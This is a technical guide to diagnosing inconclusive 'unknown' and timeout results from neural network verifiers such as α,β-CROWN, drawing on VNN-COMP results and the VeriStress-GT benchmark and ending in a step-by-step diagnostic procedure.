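Most of the increase comes from SobolBox, whose UNSAT answers were never proofs. For some larger networks, NNV also used a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees. For CORA, NeuralSAT and PyRAT, the increase was 32 out of 3,382 UNSAT answers, or about 1%. This better indicates how often numerical precision affects the result for tools that aim at proofs, though some of the 32 answers may be for the same instances.

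Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance can turn a property that holds into one that is violated, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct. The organisers' 2026 rules now require the input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the organisers can't use the counterexample to penalise another tool's UNSAT answer. They acknowledge that results very close to the threshold can still depend on how the software runs the network.

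### When a tool should answer "unknown"

A cautious tool sets an allowance for rounding error, based on the size of the network and the precision of the arithmetic. It reports UNSAT only if its lower bound exceeds the threshold by more than the allowance, and SAT only if its counterexample still violates the property when replayed. Otherwise, it returns "unknown".

The competition's scoring also favours this, because a verifier loses no points for an "unknown" under either tolerance, but does lose points for a proof that the organisers count as incorrect.

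Higher precision shrinks the allowance, but more time does not. For a ReLU network with a linear specification, exact fractions remove it completely. A tool using them would prove that y is never above 1, but only for the mathematical network. The 32-bit version would still return 1.00000012 at x = 1 + 3 × 2⁻²³.

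## How can the cause be read from the solver's output?

Many inconclusive runs end with only a word such as "unknown" or "timeout", and tools use these words in different ways. The elapsed time, the last step the tool finished and the bounds it reached are better evidence of the cause, and a few extra runs can then confirm it.

### What the label means

α,β-CROWN's Python interface returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial that the search runs under a budget, and that the result is inconclusive if the budget runs out first. The budget is usually a time limit, 360 seconds by default, but a user can also cap the number of search rounds. An "unknown" after ten seconds may therefore only mean that the run reached its cap.

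alabsystems' *ny* describes a small, early-stage research verifier that gives a reason for every "unknown": a timeout, an unsupported operator or an exhausted budget of subproblems. Its exit code is 3 after a timeout and 2 after any other "unknown", so a script that runs thousands of questions can count the two separately without reading the logs.

A specification can have several parts, such as one for each of the nine wrong classes in a ten-class classifier. The tool reports SAT if it finds a counterexample in any part, UNSAT if it rules one out in every part, and "unknown" otherwise. A tool that proves eight parts and leaves one open prints the same label as a tool that leaves all nine open, so the user has to look for the open class in the log.

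*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source verifier that got this rule wrong. One of its routines appeared to return only the answer for the last part it checked. If an earlier part had a counterexample and the last part had none, the tool could print UNSAT for a false property. The developers have since corrected the routine.

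### When a wrapper changes the label

Many users run a verifier through a script that records only a label and a time. The competition's scoring also loses information, since a timeout, an error and an "unknown" all earn zero points.

CTRAIN, a library for training networks that are easier to verify, calls α,β-CROWN to check them. The code on its *abCROWN* page shows that if α,β-CROWN stops with any exception, CTRAIN's script prints the error and returns "unknown". An unsupported operator or a memory failure can therefore get the same label as a search that ran out of time.

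If α,β-CROWN itself returns "unknown", the script prints a message that it is penalising the running time because of a timeout, even if the run ended after three seconds. It then records the running time as ten times the time limit, or ten times the elapsed time if the run went over the limit. This penalty is reasonable for choosing settings automatically, because it counts heavily against settings that fail. But it replaces the true running time, which is one of the best clues to the cause.

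The recorded number still allows a partial reconstruction. With the default limit of 600 seconds and the default penalty factor of 10, an "unknown" can have three kinds of recorded time:

| Recorded time | What happened |
|---|---|
| The fixed constant MAX_LOSS | α,β-CROWN raised an exception, or a second limit of 720 seconds passed |
| Exactly 6,000 seconds | α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" before its 600 seconds were over |
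| More than 6,000 seconds | α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after more than 600 seconds |

One version of the script runs α,β-CROWN in a separate process and stops it after 1.2 times the normal time limit. To tell whether a run hit this second limit or raised an exception, the user has to check the printed output, which would contain the error message from an exception.

### Bounds and open subproblems

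The verdict "unknown" doesn't show how close the verifier came to a proof. In α,β-CROWN, the user can get output bounds instead of a verdict by calling the function that computes them on the same network and input set. Li and colleagues note that setting the maximum number of search rounds to 1 skips the splitting and returns the plain CROWN bound. Repeating the call with up to 100 rounds shows how much splitting improves the bound.

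During the search, the most useful figures are the number of open subproblems and the worst bound among them. The table uses 20 copies of the two-ReLU network y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), each with its own input, and the property that the sum of their outputs stays above −0.1. In each round, the tool splits every open subproblem once. The table compares splitting the second ReLUs with splitting the first ReLUs while keeping the neuron limits from the root.

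| Rounds | Second ReLUs: open subproblems | Second ReLUs: worst bound | First ReLUs: open subproblems | First ReLUs: worst bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −10 | 1 | −10 |
| 5 | 32 | −7.5 | 32 | −10 |
| 10 | 386 | −5 | 1,024 | −10 |
| 15 | 121 | −2.5 | 32,768 | −10 |
| 20 | 0 | proved | 1,048,576 | −10 |

After five rounds, the worst bound distinguishes the two searches, because it has improved by 2.5 in one and not at all in the other. Both have 32 open subproblems at that point. A growing list of open subproblems is not in itself a bad sign, since the successful search reaches its peak of 562 after round 11 and finishes nine rounds later.

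The worst bound is harder to interpret if the tool always continues with the newest subproblem. One half of the first split can then wait until almost the end, and its low bound stays the worst however much the tool has proved in the meantime. In this case, the share of the input set that the tool has already proved is a better measure of progress, if it can be read from the log.

TorchLean's *Verification Certificates* page describes a modified α,β-CROWN script that exports more than the log contains. It writes the input box, lower bounds and thresholds of each finished subproblem to a file. α,β-CROWN counts a subproblem as proved if at least one lower bound is above its matching threshold. TorchLean, which works with the proof assistant Lean, can check these comparisons and confirm that every box lies inside the original input set. It does not recompute the bounds, so the file is not an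 independent proof. The file can still help with diagnosis, because many tiny boxes in one region show where the search had to split the input into small pieces.

### A benchmark with known answers

An inconclusive result is easier to interpret if the correct answer is known. Troxell and colleagues built VeriStress-GT, a test set of 225 robustness questions with known answers. In almost all of them, the construction of the network or its input set guarantees that the property is true, so any result other than UNSAT is a failure of the tool.

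One family of instances uses the same idea as the two-ReLU network. Its convolutional networks contain pairs of neurons that add different constants, b > c, to the same input s, so the difference ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) is never negative. The correct class gets a small positive constant plus the average of these differences, and every other class gets 0. The property "y above −0.1" is the same problem with one pair and a constant of 0.1.

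Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on a server with 32 processor cores, with a general limit of 600 seconds per question. The table gives the number of proofs:

| Family | Why the property is true | Questions | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact radius | the perturbation is below the smallest one that changes the class | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
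| Constant on the box | the first layers map the whole input set to one point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Exclusive pairs | in each pair of neurons, at least one is always active | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| Corners | the worst input is a corner, and the margin at each corner is known | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Shrinking layers | each convolutional block reduces the perturbation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
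| Paired constants | the differences are never negative | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| Softmax attention | the output can't move far enough to change the class | 17 | 17 | 0 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Linear attention | one position always gets most of the weight | 18 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Polynomial | a numerical search found no class boundary in the input set | 22 | 16 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 225 | 193 | 122 | 188 | 160 | 105 |

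The labels for the polynomial family are less certain than those for the others. Troxell and colleagues looked for a class boundary inside each input set by running an optimiser from 50 random points, and kept the question if they found none. An optimiser can miss a boundary, so finding none is strong evidence, but not proof, that the set contains no boundary.

The networks also have hand-set weights or special structures, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary trained networks. The server puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage too, because the tool gets much of its speed from graphics processors.

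Size alone explains little here. The networks that are constant on the box have up to 50 wide layers after the first step, and four of the five tools proved all of them in under six seconds on average. The exclusive pairs are conceptually simple, but NeuralSAT proved 6 of 14 and Marabou only 2.

### What the average times add

α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each proved 19 of the 31 exact-radius questions and left 12 open, but their average times were 242 and 99 seconds. Troxell and colleagues count a timeout as the full limit and leave errors and "unknown" results out of the average. If all 12 of PyRAT's failures had been timeouts at 600 seconds, its average would be at least 232 seconds. With an average of 99, at most three of them were timeouts, so at least nine runs ended in some other way. α,β-CROWN's average fits 12 timeouts and proofs that took about 17 seconds each.

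The same calculation shows that one label covers more than one outcome on the polynomial networks, where the time limit was 360 seconds. Troxell and colleagues list NeuralSAT's 11 unproved questions there as "Timeout", their table's label for every run without a proof. If all 11 had timed out, the average over the 22 questions would be 200 seconds. The published average is 140.4 seconds, which matches the average for five timeouts and 11 proofs. The other six runs were probably errors or "unknown" results.

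Proof times also suggest how close the unfinished runs were to a proof. On the polynomial networks, α,β-CROWN needed 8 to 10 seconds for ten proofs and 30 to 35 seconds for six more. It had not settled the remaining six questions after 360 seconds. No proof by either α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT took longer than 46 seconds, so the unfinished runs don't seem to have narrowly missed the limit.

In a separate test of α,β-CROWN, Troxell and colleagues raised the degree of the polynomial, with five questions per setting and a limit of 300 seconds:

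| Degree | Proved | Timeouts | Average time of the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 0 | 8.0 s |
| 18 | 4 | 1 | 8.5 s |
| 20 | 3 | 2 | 9.5 s |
| 22 | 2 | 3 | 8.9 s |

As the questions became harder, fewer proofs succeeded, but the successful ones did not take much longer. Moving the input set closer to the class boundary had the same effect, with five proofs succeeding at a distance of 0.005 and one at 0.0001. A user who looks only at the times of successful runs would not notice that the problem is getting harder.

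### Two different zeros

Neither Marabou nor PyRAT proved any of the 22 polynomial networks. Marabou returned an error on all of them, and Troxell and colleagues give no running time for it because it does not support these networks. A longer time limit would therefore not change Marabou's result. All 57 of its errors in the study come from the polynomial and attention networks.

PyRAT's average time on the same networks is 360 seconds, exactly the limit. So it accepted at least some of them, and its zero depends on the time limit. It may not have accepted all of them, because the summary table lists 40 errors for PyRAT and the linear attention networks account for only 18.

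A user can tell the two cases apart by running the tool again on a very small input set. The tool should finish quickly if it supports the network, and will print the same error if it doesn't.

The published counts for nnenum show how easily the labels can be mixed up. The figure gives no running time for nnenum on six families with 98 questions, and its caption attributes this to unsupported networks. But the summary table lists only 77 errors for nnenum, so at least 21 of these questions must have another label in the table. The figure and table also differ on its number of proofs, with 105 in one and 102 in the other.

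### Violations that don't exist

Every property in VeriStress-GT was meant to be true, but Marabou reported five violations, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these reported violations to numerical tolerances.

The exact-radius questions test this best. For each network, an integer program finds the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and each question's radius is a fraction of that perturbation's size, from 0.5 to 0.9999. Several tools reported false violations at 0.999.

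At 0.999 of the exact radius, very little margin is left. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.05 at the original input, and the lead falls linearly to zero at the exact radius. The lead at 0.999 of the radius is still positive, but only 0.00005, so a tool that accepts violations within a tolerance of 0.0001 would report a violation there.

The user can check such a claim by replaying the reported input in higher precision and without tolerance. The labels are least certain at the largest fractions, because integer programming solvers also use tolerances.

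Troxell and colleagues also ran questions with a perturbation above the exact radius, where the property is false. This is how they found the verifier that returned the answer for the last part of a specification.

### The Difficulty Profile

Counting timeouts doesn't explain why they happen, so Troxell and colleagues propose the Difficulty Profile, five numbers that anyone can compute from the network and the input set without access to the verifier's internals.

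μ(x) is the amount by which the property holds at input x. The profile uses sample points x₁, x₂, … from the input set, some of them close to its edges. The tiny constant η prevents division by zero.

- **Smallest sampled margin:** M = min μ(xᵢ). A small positive value means that the property nearly fails somewhere, and a negative one is already a counterexample.
- **Relative interval gap:** G = (M − L) / (|M| + η), where L is the lower bound on μ from interval bound propagation. It measures how loose the intervals are compared with the margin.
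- **Unstable fraction:** U is the share of neurons that are unstable according to the interval bounds. For a curved activation function, a neuron counts if its slope varies by more than a fixed amount over its interval.
- **Local complexity:** A = log(number of different gradients of μ among the samples). Before counting, the calculation divides each gradient by the largest slope of μ and rounds it to a grid.
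- **Effective dimension:** d is the average of ‖∇μ‖₁² / (‖∇μ‖₂² + η) over the samples. Here ‖∇μ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and ‖∇μ‖₂² is the sum of their squares. If r inputs matter equally and the others not at all, the ratio is r.

The network ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) computes the same function as the two-ReLU network. For "y above −0.1", with samples spread evenly from −2 to 2, the profiles are:

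| Component | ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) | ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| G | 20 | 0 |
| U | 1 | 1 |
| A | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| d | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only G differs between the two versions, and it correctly indicates which one is hard to bound. M, A and d are the same for both because they depend only on the function, and U is 1 for both because all their neurons are unstable. The effective dimension is below 1 because the gradient is zero on three quarters of the input set.

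Troxell and colleagues compared the profiles with the timeouts on VeriStress-GT and two older benchmarks. The unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when the effective dimension was small, which suggests that unstable neurons matter most when many inputs affect the margin. In the corner family, A was 0 and d was close to 0, yet the tools slowed down or timed out as G grew. For the exclusive pairs, G, U and d all rose together as the instances got harder, so we can't tell from that family which of the three causes the timeouts.

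Troxell and colleagues also used the profile to explain results on the older benchmarks. In a handwritten-digit benchmark, the last 16 questions had G above 200,000, several orders of magnitude higher than the others, and they blame loose relaxations. In a convolutional-network benchmark, seven consecutive questions had d above 1,000. At most two tools proved each of these, and they suspect that too many inputs affect the margin.

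These explanations are plausible, but the profile doesn't prove them. The effective dimension d can't exceed the number of inputs, and a handwritten digit has only 784 pixels, so d couldn't have exceeded 1,000 in the digit benchmark. A high d may therefore partly reflect larger images.

G has a similar weakness because current tools use tighter bounds than intervals. For example, suppose a ten-layer linear network turns a and b into a + b and a − b at each layer, and the property is "the first output is above −33". M is 1 and L is −991, so G is 992, yet CROWN proves the property immediately.

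A user can correct for this by replacing L with the tool's root bound. For "y above −0.1" on the two-ReLU network, α-CROWN's root bound on μ is −0.4, so the ratio falls from 20 to 5. The true margin lies between this root bound and M. If both are close to zero, the property barely holds or barely fails. If M is large and the root bound is far below zero, either the relaxation is too loose or the samples missed the worst input.

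Troxell and colleagues also tried and rejected simpler measures, including the numbers of parameters and layers. They found the parameter count did not distinguish easy large networks from hard small ones.

### Testing a suspected cause

Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 pieces of C code that range from single mathematical functions and layers to complete networks. Most have known answers. The range helps with diagnosis because a tool that fails on a single activation function has a problem other than the size of the network.

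Each run could use up to 900 seconds of processor time, 15 GB of memory and four cores. Processor time is the total across all cores, so a tool that keeps all four busy reaches the limit after 225 seconds of elapsed time. A user reading the log needs to know whether it gives processor time or elapsed time.

Manino and colleagues suspected that the poor results were partly due to missing support for the standard C mathematics library. They added explicit code for the missing functions, such as tanh, from two public libraries, but the results barely improved. Missing functions were therefore probably not the main obstacle, although the added code may itself have been too hard for the tools to analyse.

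Manino and colleagues also replayed counterexamples that network verifiers had found in the competition. For two properties, none of the 11 known counterexamples violated the property in the C version, and they removed both properties from the benchmark. A counterexample that works in one program but not in another is a typical sign that the result depends on rounding.

### A diagnostic procedure

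These steps start with the cheapest checks. A user can stop as soon as one of them gives a clear answer.

1. **Find the last step that finished.** Use the verifier's own output instead of a wrapper's summary, and note the real elapsed time. Check whether the tool read both files, finished the attack, printed a root bound and started to split.

2. **Shrink the input set.** If the tool proves the property on a very small set, it supports the network and the specification. The user can then enlarge the set step by step until the proof fails.

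For the two-ReLU network with x between −r and r, α-CROWN's root lower bound on y is −(r − 1)/2 when r is from 1 to 2. It proves "y above −0.1" when r is below 1.2 and fails for every larger r, although no attack succeeds at any r. This wide range of r with neither a proof nor a counterexample suggests a loose relaxation. The property "y above 0.1" has no such range, because α-CROWN proves it when r is below 0.9 and an attack can find a counterexample from 0.9 onwards.

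3. **Attack harder.** Use more starting points, more steps and smaller regions. For "y above 0.1" on the original input set, an attack gets stuck if it starts above 0, which is half of the set. One random start therefore misses the counterexample half the time, but ten miss it only about once in a thousand runs.

4. **Watch the worst bound.** Run the search with several time limits and compare the bounds. A steady rise means that the search is working but slow. A flat bound suggests that the tool is splitting in the wrong places or has nothing useful left to split. If the gains shrink each time as the bound approaches the threshold, the margin may be zero. Changing the property slightly, for example from "never negative" to "above −0.01", should then produce a proof quickly.

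5. **Change the batch size and the precision.** If a smaller batch prevents a memory failure, the batch was too large. If the failure happens before the first split whatever the batch size, the cause is more likely the coefficients for the inner limits. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers tests for rounding, although it also needs more memory. If the verdict changes, or the bound moves by more than its distance from the threshold, rounding affects the result.

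6. **Remove the suspect layer.** For an unsupported operator, cut the network just before the layer and check whether the error disappears. For a loose bound, compute the limits after each layer and look for a sudden jump. ny has a command that prints how the width of the bounds grows through the network. The shortened network is only a diagnostic aid, and a proof about it doesn't apply to the original.

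7. **Run a second tool.** It should use a different method, because two tools built on the same bounding library can fail for the same reason. PyRAT proved all 14 questions with exclusive pairs, for example, while NeuralSAT left eight open. If the tools disagree, replay the counterexample before trusting either answer.

The table lists the usual signs of each cause. One run can have several causes. For example, a loose root bound can lead to a long search that fills the memory.

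| Cause | Sign in the log | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported operator or specification | An error before any bound, often within seconds | A tiny input set gives the same error, and removing the layer or rewriting the condition makes it disappear |
| Too little memory for the root bound | A memory error before the first split | A smaller batch of subproblems doesn't help, but bounding the neurons in smaller groups does |
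| Too little memory for the search | A memory error after splitting has started | A smaller batch prevents or delays the error |
| Loose relaxation, no splitting | "Unknown" well before the time limit, with a root bound below the threshold | A smaller input set gives a proof, and stronger attacks on the original set still fail |
| Search too slow | The run reaches the time limit while the worst bound is still rising | A longer run gives a higher worst bound |
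| Poor choice of splits | The worst bound stays flat while the open subproblems multiply | A different splitting rule, or new neuron limits after each split, makes the bound rise |
| Nothing left to split | The run ends early, with no unstable neurons in the open subproblems | Splitting the inputs or the other nonlinear functions makes the bound rise |
| Margin at or near zero | The worst bound approaches the threshold in ever smaller steps | A slightly weaker property gets a quick proof |
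| Rounding | Verdicts differ between machines, or a counterexample fails on replay | 64-bit arithmetic changes the verdict |
| False property, missed counterexample | The bound never clears the threshold, and the smallest sampled margin is close to zero | A stronger attack or a second tool finds a valid counterexample |
| Label changed by a wrapper | The recorded label doesn't match the elapsed time or the error messages | Running the verifier directly gives a different label |

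## Which inconclusive results would more computing resolve?

More computing can mean a longer time limit, more memory or a faster machine. These resolve some inconclusive results but not others.

### Where extra computing changes little

A tool that has no rule for an operator will print the same error however long it runs. More time also barely helps a tool with a fixed relaxation, because its bound stops improving once the slopes have settled. The first 46 ACAS Xu questions in the 2026 competition are all about true properties, and SuperSimple decided none of them, according to the runtimes that Ladner and colleagues published. SuperSimple never splits, so a time limit longer than 116 seconds would not have helped.

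If a verifier runs out of memory at the root, before it splits the problem, extra memory resolves the crash as long as the coefficients then fit. Extra memory can also tighten the bound of a tool that saved space by using interval arithmetic for the intermediate-layer bounds. It helps less later in the run, because the number of open subproblems can double in every round.

More computing time doesn't settle a question that depends on rounding either. The 2026 benchmark on adaptive cruise control has 50 questions. α,β-CROWN decided all 50, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples. Together, 34 proofs and 17 counterexamples make 51 answers to 50 questions, so the organisers must have accepted both a proof and a counterexample for at least one question. Their rules allow this when the counterexample violates the property only within the tolerance.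 Higher precision might show which answer is right.

If the property is false and the attack missed the counterexample, more attack time can help, but the kind of attack matters too. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples designed to evade standard gradient attacks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT 7. SuperSimple, which uses only a standard gradient attack, found none.

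That leaves the search that runs out of time, where the answer depends on how fast the work grows.

### What a longer limit buys

The running example of P copies of the two-ReLU network shows this growth. The property is that the sum of the outputs stays above −0.1, and each extra copy multiplies the work by about 1.47 if the tool splits the second ReLUs. Suppose the tool finishes 100,000 final subproblems per second:

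| Copies | Final subproblems | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 125,491 | 1.3 seconds |
| 40 | 5.7 million | 57 seconds |
| 50 | 262 million | 44 minutes |
| 60 | 12 billion | 33 hours |
| 70 | 548 billion | 63 days |
| 100 | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ | 16,600 years |

Doubling the time limit adds about 1.8 copies, because 1.47 to the power of 1.8 is about 2. One hour is enough for 50 copies, one day for 59 and one year for 74. A faster machine has the same effect as a longer limit, so a graphics card that is ten times faster adds six copies.

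A run that times out after an hour at 51 copies therefore needs only a little more time, but a run that prints the same "timeout" at 100 copies would not finish with any practical amount of computing.

The choice of method changes these numbers far more than the hardware does. If the tool splits the first ReLUs instead, an hour is enough for only 28 copies. A relaxation that treats each copy's two ReLUs jointly proves the property for any number of copies without a search.

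A user can often forecast how long a question will take by timing smaller versions of it. Here 30, 35 and 40 copies take 1.3, 8.5 and 57 seconds, so every five copies multiply the time by about 6.8. At that rate, 50 copies would take about 44 minutes. With a real network, the user would enlarge the perturbation in steps instead of adding copies. The time then grows less regularly, so the forecast is only a rough guide.

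### Time limits in the 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN decided every question in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. Of the 209 questions it failed to decide correctly, one was an incorrect answer on SoundnessBench, which leaves 208 inconclusive results. Five image-classification benchmarks account for 190 of them.

The table gives the average time limit per question, which is the benchmark's total time budget divided by its number of questions. SuperSimple's column shows roughly how much a tool can decide without a search, although SuperSimple ran on the machine without a graphics card.

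| Benchmark | Average limit | Questions | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 20 s | 1,080 | 1,080 | 823 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 30 s | 180 | 152 | 147 |
| Vision transformers | 100 s | 200 | 123 | no results |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 s | 200 | 160 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 100 s | 200 | 177 | 35 |
| ACAS Xu | 116 s | 186 | 186 | 92 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 360 s | 60 | 38 | 11 |
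| Traffic signs | 480 s | 45 | 36 | no results |
| VGG16 | 1,200 s | 18 | 18 | no results |

A benchmark's time limit is a poor guide to how many questions a tool will decide. Twenty seconds were enough for all of safeNLP, while 480 seconds left a fifth of the traffic-sign questions open. The table also doesn't show which open questions are close to a verdict. On the CORA benchmark, Vibecheck found exactly as many proofs and counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, and four other tools came within five questions of that total. Because tools with different methods stopped at nearly the same count, the remaining 28 questions are probably hard for all current methods, and the tools may not decide many of them with a slightly longer limit.

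The Challenging Certified Training benchmark gives a better view of how the count rises with time. Konstantin Kaulen built it from runs of α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and chose the 60 questions by how long those runs took:

| Time in the original run | Questions | Decided so far |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 s | 12 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 s | 12 | 24 |
| 100 to 1,000 s | 18 | 42 |
| timeout | 18 | 42 |

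In the competition, with an average limit of 360 seconds, α,β-CROWN decided 38 of them. So nearly tripling the limit to 1,000 seconds would add about four, if the two sets of runs are comparable. They may not be, because the competition version can use different settings and may have decided some of the 18 questions that originally timed out. Kaulen also picked the questions to cover a wide range of difficulty, so the curve for all 60,000 original questions would be much flatter at the end, since 95% of them finished within 1,000 seconds.

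On ACAS Xu, the time limit no longer matters for the best tools. PyRAT never needed more than 3 seconds on any of the first 46 questions. NNV took between 19 and 98 seconds on 44 of them and left two open, which a longer limit might well have settled. Agate, which searches with plain interval bounds, proved three of the 46 in 38, 51 and 97 seconds, while PyRAT proved the same three in under 1.3 seconds each. More time would probably help Agate, but PyRAT is much quicker for a user who has both tools.

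### The same hardware with different methods

In the 2025 regular track, α,β-CROWN decided 2,575 instances and NNV decided 1,101. Kaulen and colleagues list the same type of machine for both tools, with one graphics card, but NNV uses the card only for its statistical method and runs everything else on the processor. The counts therefore don't show how much of the gap is due to the graphics card and how much to the algorithms.

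The gap was still large in 2026, when α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 instances and NNV decided 1,991 on that machine type. It varied a lot between benchmarks. Both tools decided every LinearizeNN instance, but on lsnc, a benchmark of small controllers, α,β-CROWN decided all 80 instances while NNV found 9 counterexamples and no proofs.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) compared several verifiers on the same hardware, a single processor core with 20 GB of memory. On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex decided 79.26% of the properties in two hours. BaBSB, a method that splits the input ranges, decided 98.40% in one hour on the same core. Before each split, it computes quick bounds for every candidate split and picks the one with the best result.

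### When a second tool is worth more than more time

In his Leiden thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers from the literature to see how the verifiers complement each other. He asked 100 robustness questions per network, used a perturbation of 0.012, and left every tool on its default settings, as an ordinary user would. The experiments took about one GPU-year and 16 CPU-years.

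His results show how many questions at least one suitable tool decided, and how many all of them did:

| Networks | Tools | Questions | Decided by any | Decided by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 5 on processors | 2,500 | 1,913 | 42 |
| MNIST, ReLU | 3 on graphics cards | 2,500 | 2,308 | 948 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 5 on processors | 2,500 | 972 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 3 on graphics cards | 2,500 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

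For 1,360 of the MNIST questions, whether the user got a verdict depended on which of the three graphics-card tools they chose. These figures overstate the value of adding a tool to the best one, because a single weak tool can make the last column small. König therefore also measured each tool's marginal contribution, which is how much the group's result drops without it, and its Shapley value, which averages that contribution over all possible groups. He concludes that the strongest verifiers complement each other and that no single one dominates. In his analysis of the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other could not.

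In one study, tools that ran on faster hardware didn't always decide more questions. On the MNIST networks with tanh activations, VeriNet, which runs on a CPU, decided 556 of 600 questions. The two GPU tools that support tanh, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, decided 319 between them. Developers have since improved α,β-CROWN, including by adding GenBaB's splits for curved functions, so the ranking may be different now.

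In the 2026 results, CORA and SobolBox together decided all 62 questions in the Collins benchmark, which tests networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft equipment. CORA proved all 45 true properties but found none of the 17 counterexamples, while SobolBox found all 17 counterexamples and reported only one proof. Running CORA for longer might never have produced a counterexample. Because CORA supplies the proofs, a user who runs both tools doesn't need to trust SobolBox's unsound UNSAT answers.

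When the work grows exponentially, splitting a time limit between two tools only slightly reduces what each can prove. In the P-copy example, a tool can prove 49 copies in half an hour and 50 in a full hour.

A second tool's verdict still needs to be checked. In 2024, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou's competition version was unsound on the vision transformer benchmark. According to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), the Gurobi solver could report that no counterexample existed on instances where the Marabou team expected one. This is another reason to be cautious about ACT's 200 proofs on the same benchmark in 2026.

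### Stopping hopeless runs early

Timeouts use a disproportionate share of computing time. The 2,994 timeouts among the 60,000 certified-training questions took 1,000 seconds each, or almost 35 days in total. Even if the other runs averaged 10 seconds, the 5% that timed out would account for 84% of the computing time.

Shortening the limit to 100 seconds would save 31 of those 35 days, but would lose every proof that takes between 100 and 1,000 seconds. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, instead trained models to predict from the features of a branch-and-bound run whether it will time out, and stopped the runs predicted to do so. This cut the total running time by 64% on average, while the verifier certified a "comparable number" of instances.

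Stopping a run early proves nothing that the full run would have missed, but it saves time that can go to a second tool or to longer runs on the questions most likely to be resolved. Usually the full run would also have been inconclusive, though occasionally more time would have resolved the question. A run stopped too soon can go back in the queue, whereas a hopeless run that continues wastes the rest of its time limit.

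If a user decides to wait, doubling the time limit after each timeout is a safe approach. The failed runs together then take less time than the limit on the last run, even if every run starts from scratch. Some tools can avoid part of the repetition by saving the open subproblems. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a branch-and-bound procedure that returns its remaining splits with the verdict and starts the next query from them. This is sound even for a different query, because the splits still cover every case. It usually makes verification much faster, but it can slow it down if the tool has saved too many splits, since the new query must bound each one.

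How much a timeout matters also depends on what the verdict is used for. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses α,β-CROWN to find circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on a task. Its greedy algorithm considers one component at a time and removes it only if the remaining circuit is provably close to the full network over a whole set of inputs. With a 45-second limit, 1 to 5% of the queries timed out.

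If the algorithm treats a timeout as a failed check, it keeps the component. The final circuit still has its guarantee, but it may be larger than necessary because the timed-out check didn't prove that the component is needed. Short time limits make sense because there are so many queries. A network with 1,000 components needs 1,000 queries for one greedy pass, which takes up to 12.5 hours at 45 seconds each. A binary search needs only about ten queries but gives a weaker kind of minimality.

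### Choosing what to do next

Waiting is worthwhile if run times on smaller versions of the question suggest that the verifier will finish in the time available. If they don't, the user should try other settings, then another tool. Retraining makes sense when the verifier can't answer many questions about the same network and the network can still be changed. If the network is fixed, the remaining option is to ask a narrower question.

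Users can test different settings quickly by giving each one the same few minutes and comparing the worst bounds and the numbers of open subproblems. The useful settings to change are the splitting rule, whether to compute new neuron limits after each split, and the use of cutting planes. For example, the algorithm in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) runs a separate multi-tree search to collect cuts before the main search starts. This leaves less time for the main search, so it helps only on questions that need many splits.

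**Changing tools** is the better choice if the error comes from an unsupported operator, or if the bound stays flat under every setting.

**Retraining** can remove the relaxation gap. If each copy in the example used the equivalent form ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)), plain intervals would prove the property for 100 copies at once. In practice, certified training lowers accuracy, and the user must verify the new network from scratch because proofs about the old weights no longer apply. Retraining is rarely justified to resolve a single inconclusive result.

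**Narrowing the question** means proving less, either with a weaker condition on the output or on a smaller input set. For 50 copies, at 100,000 final subproblems per second, the effect is large:

| Property | Each input between | Final subproblems | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| total above −0.1 | −2 and 2 | 262 million | 44 minutes |
| total above −5.1 | −2 and 2 | 5.7 million | 57 seconds |
| total above −0.1 | −1.5 and 1.5 | 2.0 million | 20 seconds |

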